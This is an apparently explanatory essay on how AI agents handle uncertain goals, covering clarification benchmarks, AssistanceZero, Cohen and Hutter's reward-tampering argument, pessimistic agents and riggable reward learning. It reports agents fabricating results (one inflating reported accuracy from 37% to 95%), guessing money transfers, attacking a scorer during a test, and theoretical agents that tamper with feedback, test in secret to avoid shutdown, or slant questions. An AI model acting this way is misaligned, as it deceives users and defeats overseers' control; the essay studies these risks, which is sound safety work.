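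A wrong guess matters more when a system can change files or move money. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made parts of the instructions vague or removed them. It distinguished the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) and the constraints on what the agent could do. For example, a request to count the lines in a file might include the file's name but not what to produce.

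They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed all the original constraints, even those missing from its instructions:

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
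| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal still counted as unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. Failing an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it is somewhat harsh, but real users do forget to state such rules, and the agents went ahead as if there were none.

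How often agents asked for clarification depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the same five models and all the incomplete instructions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examined what agents do first when a request is ambiguous. The agent changed something before seeking clarification in 38.8% of 495 runs, and sought clarification without changing anything in 56.8%, according to an automatic check. On clear tasks, the rate of needless questions ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed the fewest clear tasks, so asking more often isn't always an improvement.

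An earlier study found that agents sometimes invented an answer instead of stopping. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They call it "blind goal-directedness" when an agent pursues a goal without considering whether it is safe, feasible or clear. Thirty of their 90 tasks were ambiguous or lacked important details. Averaged over nine models, agents showed blind goal-directedness on 74.0% of these 30 tasks and carried out the unwanted action on 42.6%. In one case, GPT-4.1 guessed both the amount and the account for a money transfer, and sent the entire $2,350 from a checking account.

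In another case, the user wanted to make sure a proposal would be accepted. GPT-5 deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, when it could have improved the grammar or style.

These rates don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the problem. Most of the agents also had no normal way to ask, because their instructions allowed them to return only code or a signal meaning "wait", "fail" or "done". OpenAI's computer-use model had instructions not to ask for confirmation. Instead of fabricating results, the agents could have reported failure, though their instructions discouraged that too.

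Shayegani and colleagues then added a prompt telling agents to consider safety and reflect before each step. On the ambiguous tasks, Claude Opus 4's rate of blind goal-directedness fell from 56.7% to 20.0%, but GPT-5's fell only from 86.6% to 73.3%. Newer models have replaced both, and the study doesn't show how the replacements would behave.

### A missing detail or a mistaken goal

Most of these tests measure whether a system notices that a detail is missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* built one by deleting an object or a container from household instructions, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks, the test gives it the original instruction. The omission is visible in the request, and the user could supply the missing detail in a word or two.

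A mistaken goal concept is harder to notice, because a request such as "Get this proposal accepted" can look complete. If a system takes it to mean "make the proposal look as strong as possible", it can invent results without needing any more information from the user. To ask a useful question, it would first have to realise that the user might want only honest improvements.

Some tests would even penalise that question. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the user's list of preferences defines what is relevant, and any reasonable assumption is acceptable for everything else. This is a fair rule for drawing charts. But suppose somebody used it to test a system whose goal was to make people happy, with a list that covered where the people lived but not whether they had minds. A question about minds would count as irrelevant.

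The tests by Sikes and Sreedharan come closer to the problem, because the stated goals look complete and the only clues to the user's other goals are in the user's plan and beliefs. The missing constraints in AM-Bench also come close, because an agent may see no sign that a rule is absent. In both cases, though, the researchers hid a goal or rule they already knew. A misunderstanding that nobody has thought of is much harder to test for, because the test designer has to think of it first.

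Methods such as ClarifyGPT wouldn't help if all of a model's attempts rested on the same mistaken idea, as with the decoy tank.

### How training can discourage questions

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that the usual form of RLHF discourages asking because it rewards a model for producing a single reply that people rate highly. A question becomes useful only after the user answers it, so a guess can look more helpful at first.

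Suppose 60% of the people who make a certain request mean A and 40% mean B. A correct reply is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Answering a question takes a little effort, which costs the user 0.1:

| What the model does | Average value of this reply alone | Average value after one more exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as if the user meant A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks which they meant | 0 | 0.9 |

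Real raters may give a good question some credit, but they would have to imagine the rest of the conversation to value it properly. The table also assumes that the user wouldn't correct a wrong guess.

One remedy is to judge a question by the reply it makes possible. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024), cited by Sikes and Sreedharan, describes a method of this kind. The training process simulates how people with different intentions would answer the question and how the model would then reply. The question gets a higher rating if those replies suit the people better than an immediate guess would.

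This kind of training still has to account for the burden that questions place on the user. Otherwise, it may produce a model that asks too many, like the one trained to ask questions in the kitchen experiment by Nguyen-Hien's group.

Training is probably not the only reason models don't ask. GPT-5.4 asked far more questions when prompted to, and the agents in AM-Bench asked more in one harness than in others. Companies can therefore change this behaviour to some extent without retraining a model.

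### Learning a goal in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant, AssistanceZero, on a complete task whose goal it doesn't know. It helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see a plan of the house. Both receive the same reward, so this is an assistance game.

The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 positions, and each can contain one of ten kinds of block, including air. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many for the enumeration algorithm. Instead, a neural network estimates the probability of each kind of block at each position from everything that has happened so far. These estimates consist of only 11,000 numbers. When the person places part of a wall, the network updates its estimates for the rest of the house.

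These separate estimates don't include every way the blocks might depend on each other, but they are enough to calculate a move's expected reward. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. If the assistant gives a block a 70% chance of being correct, placing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 30%, it is worth −0.4, so the assistant would usually do better to wait or work elsewhere.

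The network also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses both predictions in Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates different sequences of moves to choose a promising one. AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, also used this kind of planning.

AssistanceZero helped much more than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, because it separates prediction from action. PPO had to learn both from the reward alone. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. In simulations, the best version of PPO built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated person needed an average of 158 building actions, down from 200 when working alone.

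To train the assistant, the researchers needed a realistic simulated person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and trained a model to imitate them. This model alone built too slowly, while simulated people that only maximised reward built much faster than real ones. A combination of imitation and planning matched real people's speed fairly well, and they used it to train the final assistant.

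They then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three different assistants in random order. One assistant was an expert human player. Another was an AI model that had learned to imitate such a player, through a process similar to an early stage in training chatbots. Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5:

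| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person removed a block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

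This shows that a system can remain uncertain among an enormous number of goals and still be useful. But AssistanceZero could not ask questions in words, because its only actions were moving, placing and breaking blocks. It learned by watching and by making mistakes that were easy to undo. Its goals were also always arrangements of known blocks, so it never had to work out whether the person cared about anything besides the blocks.

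Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. They haven't tested this, and it would teach the assistant only about goals that the written task descriptions capture.

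### What developers tell their models

AI companies also give their models written guidance on when to ask. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct a model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the drawbacks of asking. In a live conversation, the model should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help. It should ask first if the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

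Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to check in more often than a simple task requires. On long tasks, it tells Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting for a reply, such as asking a question while continuing with other work or making choices that people can easily reverse. It also tells Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

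Both sets of rules resemble an informal value-of-information calculation, and they share its weakness when a model has confidently misunderstood the goal.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This suggests that the agent asks more when there is more to be unsure about. But the data come from ordinary use, where nobody had recorded what each user wanted, so they can't show how often the agent should have asked and didn't.

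## When testing a hypothesis means interfering with the feedback

An agent that is unsure about its goal can ask a person or run an experiment. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that, for one pair of hypotheses, the informative experiment is to tamper with the agent's own feedback, and that the result would encourage the agent to keep tampering. The argument concerns agents that learn from rewards, plan far ahead and are much more capable than today's. Cohen explains it step by step in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

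### The box and the camera

The thought experiment assumes away most of the difficulty of specifying a goal. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, and an agent has to make the number go up. The agent can't read the box directly. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

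After some time, the agent has a record of its actions and rewards. One hypothesis that fits the record is that reward equals the number on the box. Another is that reward equals the number the camera captures. Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's own computation than the camera is. Other hypotheses also fit, such as that reward equals the number sent down the wire from the camera, but the argument needs only two.

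| Situation | Number on the box | Reward if it follows the box | Reward if it follows the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The world improves | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A paper marked "1" covers the camera | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Ordinary experience only adds rows like the top two, where the hypotheses agree. The tank example had the same kind of gap, because it had no pictures of tanks in sunshine. A correctly labelled picture of one would have favoured the rule that the team wanted. Here the missing row favours the wrong hypothesis, because the reward passes through the camera even though the designers clearly meant the box.

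The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives an example without magic. An agent gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person, so it might try gluing a photograph of a smile to the lens.

### What the experiment is worth

To separate the two hypotheses, the agent has to make the box and the camera disagree. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter describe the agent showing the camera a piece of paper with a different number on it. The agent receives the number on the paper as its reward, which contradicts the box hypothesis. No version of this experiment could count against the camera hypothesis, because the agent receives only what the camera sees, whatever it does to the box.

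Suppose the agent currently earns 0.6 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.2. If that hypothesis is true, the agent can hold a "1" in front of the lens and earn 1 per step. The expected gain from finding out is

0.2 × (1 − 0.6) × 1,000 = 80

The test takes about one step, so the agent gives up at most 0.6. Even an agent that was 99.8% sure that the box mattered would expect to gain 0.8 from the test, which is still more than it gives up. The same value-of-information calculation gave a system reason to ask about lifelike figures.

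After the test, the agent tries to maximise the number its camera records. It can hold up a piece of paper with a "1" on it, but somebody might take the paper away. Cohen imagines the agent raising its chance of full reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. An agent that cares only about expected reward will make that improvement however much energy it takes, and it could always guard the camera better against people, cosmic rays or comets. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently capable agent would leave none for us.

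### Why a question doesn't settle it

The agent could ask a person whether they care about the box or the camera. The person would say "the box" whichever hypothesis was true, because they are reporting what they want, not how the equipment delivers rewards. The answer is equally likely under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of the camera hypothesis at 0.2, and the test is still worth 80. The agent now knows what the person intended, but its designers built it to pursue reward. As Soares pointed out, knowing an intention is different from being motivated by it.

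The same ambiguity returns if designers have the agent learn what to pursue from answers instead of rewards, because the answers still reach it through a microphone or a keyboard. Cohen describes a chatbot whose user occasionally says, "Perfect, that's great." The chatbot might aim to do whatever earns the praise, or it might aim to receive those words. Asking "Did you mean that I should help you, or that I should hear you praise me?" doesn't settle which, because the reply comes through the same microphone. In general, according to Cohen and colleagues, an agent that learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

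The designers could also give the agent counterexamples by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward was wrong". Cohen replies that a small change would make the camera hypothesis fit every correction the designers have made. The agent could suppose that reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He allows that enough complications of this kind might make the hypothesis so contrived that the agent would never take it seriously, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

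The systems in earlier sections don't face this problem because their hypothesis classes are too small to include the idea that the goal is to receive certain feedback. Inverse reward design considers only how much an engineer cares about grass and lava, and AssistanceZero considers only arrangements of blocks. A designer could keep that idea out of a more capable system's hypothesis class too, but this conflicts with the remedy for the decoy tank, which was a richer class. A system that can form the hypothesis "made of steel" without help can probably also form "what the camera sees".

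### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen lists the assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for useful information.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Its available actions include some way to gain enough power to secure its reward.
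6. It would beat people in a contest that it was possible to win.

The assumption that an agent forms hypotheses is reasonable if the agent has to adapt. Cohen imagines one that plays 50 rounds of each new video game and then moves on. It can succeed only by using the early rounds to work out what earns points. A system with one narrow job may never need to do this, because training can build in the right behaviour.

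The rational planning assumption is about what developers will build by default. Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce agents that value information, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, and he has designed an agent that violates the assumption.

A bias toward simple hypotheses can prevent the test, as it would for a chess program. The simple hypothesis is that reward comes from winning. The alternative is that the program is running on a computer on Earth and gets reward when that computer registers a win, however that happens. This is so much more complicated that a rational agent would spend no time on it. But an agent that works in the world already needs detailed models of cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

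The required bias depends on how long the agent plans to act. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability. In the example with 1,000 steps, ten extra bits would reduce the probability of the camera hypothesis to about 0.001, and the test would no longer be worth a step. For a billion steps, thirty extra bits would be enough. Thirty bits is not much information, but to impose this bias, designers would need to know how a particular agent represents its hypotheses. Cohen offers no tested way to impose it.

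The assumption that an agent loses little by experimenting looks weaker if people are watching. A piece of paper costs almost nothing, but the agent may lose everything if somebody sees it and switches the agent off. The agent expects 600 points over 1,000 steps without the test. If it runs the test, it expects about 680 if nobody intervenes and none if it is switched off at once. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a shutdown is below about 12%. Cohen agrees that an agent that couldn't resist a shutdown would avoid doing anything that looked bad, and he thinks the argument probably fails for agents that are only moderately capable. His argument relies on a much more capable agent finding a low-risk experiment. Good monitoring could therefore protect people from weaker agents, but it would also give a stronger one a reason to test in secret.

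The assumption about power is hard to check. It fails for an agent that can only move chess pieces but is more plausible for one that can act in many ways in the real world. The interviewer points out that large, capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that doing so is hard.

The final assumption is nearly true by definition, since "sufficiently advanced" roughly means that the agent would win. Cohen argues that using other AI systems as guards would fail if they also wanted to control their own rewards, because the stronger agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument doesn't apply to guards that don't pursue reward.

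The conclusion is sensitive to how confident one is in each assumption. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns credences to the assumptions and argues that the probability of such a catastrophe is above 35%. If six independent assumptions each had an 84% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 35%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%.

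### Whether trained agents pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) doubts that training will produce "reward optimizers". He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. If its task were to eat pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. In his view, reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to change a network, and the trained network needn't represent or value it.

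The interviewer explains the idea with dogs. Suppose somebody breeds only the dog in each litter that is best at a trick. After many generations the dogs do the trick well, but none of them ever learns that anybody was selecting them. The CoinRun agents, which learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, are a real example of training that didn't produce the intended behavior.

Cohen gives two replies. He first suggests dropping the word "reward" and considering what an agent needs to succeed at a series of unfamiliar games. The agent has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it could interfere with that observation. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

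Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained system may be an exception. One person might say that a chess program believes reward comes only from winning, and another might say that it just wants to win. Cohen regards these as the same claim. Either way, the program is very strongly biased towards the goal its designers intended, so the assumption about bias fails and the argument doesn't apply.

Human evolution, which Soares also used as an example, seems to support Turner, since few people make it their goal to leave many descendants. Cohen responds that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people actually lived. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for humans to have adapted to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test an agent in imagined situations and quickly correct any behaviour that would earn less reward there.

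Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different systems in mind. In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which make rewarded actions more likely without requiring the agent to predict its rewards. Cohen's argument fits best where an agent predicts future reward and plans to increase it. AssistanceZero already plans in roughly this way, though its environment contains only blocks. Other writers disagree too. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which asks for proofs or experiments, notes that Gwern thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do target reward.

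Turner's objection seems right about a network that learns a fixed skill and then stops learning. It is less convincing for an agent that has to learn, while it works, what counts as success. Any system that asks which goal was meant is an agent of this second kind, because it relies on incoming observations to work out what to pursue.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

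This supports the assumption that capable agents will form hypotheses about where their score comes from and put effort into checking them. It doesn't show an agent resolving an ambiguity about its goal, because the instructions were clear. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so they already knew the difference between doing the task and getting a passing score.

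The incident is also mixed evidence on Turner's objection. Seeking a pass without doing the intended work looks like reward optimisation. But the score came from an evaluation rather than from training, and many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Some also risked failing their own task to gather information for other agents, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own reward. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

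### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem: myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, inverse reinforcement learning and risk aversion. These are separate from decoupled feedback, which is meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting the feedback people give on those actions.

A myopic agent cares only about rewards in the near future. With five steps left instead of 1,000, the test in the earlier example has an expected gain of at most 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, which is less than the possible loss of 0.6. An agent that plans for one hour also has little time to gain power. But Cohen warns that if it could break the clock within an hour and a half, the hour might never end, so designers also have to consider how long breaking the clock would take.

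Cohen has proposed combining myopia with physical isolation. A person sits in a sealed room with the agent, asks it questions and gives it rewards. The episode ends before the person leaves, so the agent gains nothing from influencing events outside. It can still learn from the records of previous episodes. It might persuade the person to reward falsehoods that sound convincing, but Cohen considers this a problem that people could safely work on by trial and error. The main drawback is that the agent can help the world only through what the person understands and takes out of the room.

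Myopia also weakens an agent's incentive to ask questions. An agent that optimizes only its next reward, like a chatbot rated on a single reply, gains nothing from an answer that helps it later. A designer would have to choose a horizon long enough for the agent to benefit from asking questions but too short for it to benefit from tampering.

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that. Cohen prefers this approach to his own proposals. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious error. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* disputes arguments from six sources that such systems could threaten human survival. The drawback is that an accurate imitator would ask about a goal only when the person it copies would have asked, and would overlook any distinctions that person would overlook, such as whether happy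 people need minds.

Quantilization, proposed by Jessica Taylor, is a compromise between imitating and maximising. The system considers how a person might act and picks at random from the best of those options, such as the top 10%. If the person has probability *p* of doing something and the system picks from the top fraction *q*, the system's probability of doing it is at most *p*/*q*. With the top 10%, if the person has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action, the system has at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

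This protection depends on an accurate model of the person. In an unfamiliar situation, a good model spreads some probability over actions that can't be ruled out. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a disastrous plan that no real person would follow. A system that picks from the top trillionth of options could then choose that plan every time, so it is effectively an ordinary maximiser. Cohen suggests a model that assigns probability to an action only when there is strong evidence that a person would take it. The system requests another demonstration with the leftover probability, so it asks for help when the model is least certain.

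In inverse reinforcement learning, a close relative of the reward-learning methods in earlier sections, the system infers a goal from what people do. Cohen argues that this approach has its own version of the camera problem. The system receives a person's actions as a recording, so whatever the person was trying to achieve in the world, every action also reliably caused human-like actions to enter the machine. A system that took this effect to be the goal would seize control of its input and keep feeding itself human-like actions. Cohen thinks an inverse reinforcement learning system might be somewhat more likely to dismiss this reading as implausible. That is a reasonable hope, since hardly anybody acts in order to be recorded, but it depends on the system's prior.

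### An agent that expects the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) instead describe an agent that may hold the camera hypothesis but avoids acting on it because it also considers hypotheses in which tampering goes badly.

The agent keeps a list of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and gives each a probability. It takes the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its total belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. Suppose it has three models of the box and camera:

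| World-model | Probability | Reward per step if it keeps working | Reward per step if it covers the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward follows the box | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reward follows the camera | 0.39 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reward follows the camera, but falls to zero forever if the agent covers it | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average covers the camera. With β = 0.995, the pessimistic agent has to consider all three models, so it keeps working. With β = 0.95, it only has to consider the top two, and it sees no harm in covering the camera.

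Past data can't refute a hypothesis about something that has never happened. This fact caused the trouble, but the agent's safety guarantee also depends on it. For any event *E*, such as the agent covering its camera, there is a pessimistic model that makes the same predictions as the true model of the world until *E* happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, every observation supports both models equally well, so the agent can't rule out the pessimistic one. If β is high enough to include that model, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or let somebody else decide.

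Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*

where *w* is the probability it gave the gloomy twin at the start. If *w* is 0.001, a β of 0.9999 limits the risk to 10%, and a β of 0.99999 limits it to 1%. With a β of 0.99, the formula guarantees nothing. Designers can raise *w* in practice by letting a person choose the agent's actions for an initial period, since this reduces the probability of models that predict badly.

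The designers don't have to describe *E*, or even think of it, so the result is unusually relevant to cases they overlooked, such as the lava and the animatronic figures.

Pessimism alone would keep the agent from trying anything, so it has a mentor, who can be a person. At each step, the agent randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, according to the probabilities it assigns them. It estimates how much reward the mentor would earn if both models were true. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. It also defers if all its options have a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers approaches zero.

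The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. The agent eventually picks heads more than half the time, however high β is. Both options are familiar, so pessimism doesn't stop it from learning which is better.

Letting the mentor act has an advantage over asking for approval. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor might not recognise that a complicated plan leads to disaster, even if they would never end up following that plan themselves. But the agent still treats reward as its goal. It hands one action over to the mentor and learns what reward followed. It doesn't ask what the mentor wants, so it may never find out whether the designers meant the box or the camera.

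The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's way of acting are among the agent's hypotheses, so realizability is still necessary. They also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum, and that the class of world-models is rich enough to detect *E*. People must also trust the mentor not to cause *E*. For example, if the mentor covers the camera to clean it, that sets a precedent, and the guarantee no longer applies to that event. The agent also avoids unprecedented good outcomes, so it would be a poor choice for inventing a new kind of medicine unless the mentor took the new steps.

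The biggest practical obstacle is computation. The agent is tractable only when its class of world-models is very simple, and the result about matching the mentor doesn't specify how long that will take. Cohen points to RAMBO, developed independently by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, as a possible approximation. One neural network chooses actions to earn reward, while another models the environment as unfavourably as past data allow. The three researchers tested it on learning from a fixed set of recorded data, where the agent can't run experiments. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be safe and more capable than people.

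## Questions that change the answer

An AI system can spoil the feedback it gets by how it words a question, even if it doesn't tamper with any camera or keyboard and receives exactly what the person said. Suppose the system doesn't know whether people want it to bake cakes or to kill people. If it asks plainly, they answer "cake". But it could also word the question so seductively that somebody answers "death".

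The choice comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, used it to show how an agent's present values can distort what it learns. His agent gives each goal a probability of 0.5, and it can make either one cake or three deaths. It judges each outcome by the goal it will have learned by then. If it can also choose how to word the question, it has three options:

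| What it does first | What it then believes people want | What it does next | Value by the goal it has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks plainly | Cake | Bakes one cake | 1 |
| Doesn't ask | Either, with equal probability | Causes three deaths | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Asks seductively | Death | Causes three deaths | 3 |

An agent that maximises the last column will ask the seductive question. In Armstrong's cases, the agent can't choose the wording, and it prefers not to ask if it expects to hear "cake". If it could instead make three cakes or one death, it would sacrifice some value to have somebody confirm "cake". The agent favours whichever goal is easier to satisfy, so people might not notice the fault while the easier goal is the right one.

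Armstrong points out that a system with a good model of people could slant their answers more subtly, by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or using a word that they understand differently. It could also choose its examples. Pulling a lever that diverts a train into one person to save several is formally similar to pushing a person in front of the train, but people tend to react to the two cases differently. If sacrificing one person for several would make its task easier, the system could ask only about the lever.

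The same incentive can affect a system that never asks about its goal. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and tries to raise the score. It may learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings or has simpler wishes. There is some evidence of related behaviour in language models. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 experiments, by Wen and co-authors and by Williams and co-authors, in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

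### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In 2020, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, gave a precise account of the problem. Their agent learns a reward function while also acting to maximise it. A history *h* is the full sequence of its actions and observations. The learning process *ρ* is a rule that gives each reward function *R* a probability after each history. If the agent follows a policy *π*, and *ξ* stands for its initial beliefs about its environment, the reward function it can expect to learn is

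*e*(*π*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *π*, *ξ*) Σ *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) *R*

Summing over histories and reward functions gives a weighted average of reward functions, such as half "cake" and half "death". The learning process is riggable if this average, taken from the start or from any later point, depends on the agent's policy. The cake or death process is riggable because asking plainly gives "cake" and asking seductively gives "death".

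A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out a fact that was settled beforehand. Each possible environment *μ* has its own probabilities *P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) for the correct reward function, where *η* is the rule that assigns them. The agent's actions affect only what it knows about *μ*:

*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*, *ξ*)

In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer. Rewards come more easily to a banker, who gets 10, than to a doctor, who gets 1. Whether the child is really learning depends on what the parents would say:

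| What the child believes about the parents | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but on either career with equal probability | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable, but influenceable |
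| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns a fact by asking either of them. If the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child can't steer the result, but there may still be no fact to discover. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines its career, even though the child doesn't know this.

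Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because a Bayesian agent can expect to learn from evidence but can't expect it to move its beliefs in a direction the agent chooses. If the agent expected some piece of evidence to make it more confident of a claim on average, it should already be more confident.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward function after every complete history, so an agent would behave identically under both. But what the agent learns about in the uninfluenceable process can be very artificial. In the case with four equally likely combinations, one solution is that when both parents say "banker", the correct reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's, which no family would mean.

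An unriggable process can even allow an agent to reverse its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it plays one side and gets its reward if the other wins. The probability that its goal is for white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

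A riggable process can lead an agent to choose a policy even though another was guaranteed to do better under every reward function it might learn. Such an agent "sacrifices reward with certainty". Suppose a child can earn 10 points as a banker or 1 as a doctor. The mother will answer "banker", the father will answer "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 point. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, although asking her makes every outcome worse by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some average-preserving relabelling of its reward functions would lead an optimal agent to do so.

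### The answer the person would have given

One remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an agent that has to maximise a reward function written on a note in an envelope. If the goal is whatever somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If the goal is what somebody would have written in an hour's time had they never switched the agent on, the agent again can't affect it. It can still write its own note, but it learns nothing by doing so about the note that would otherwise have been there.

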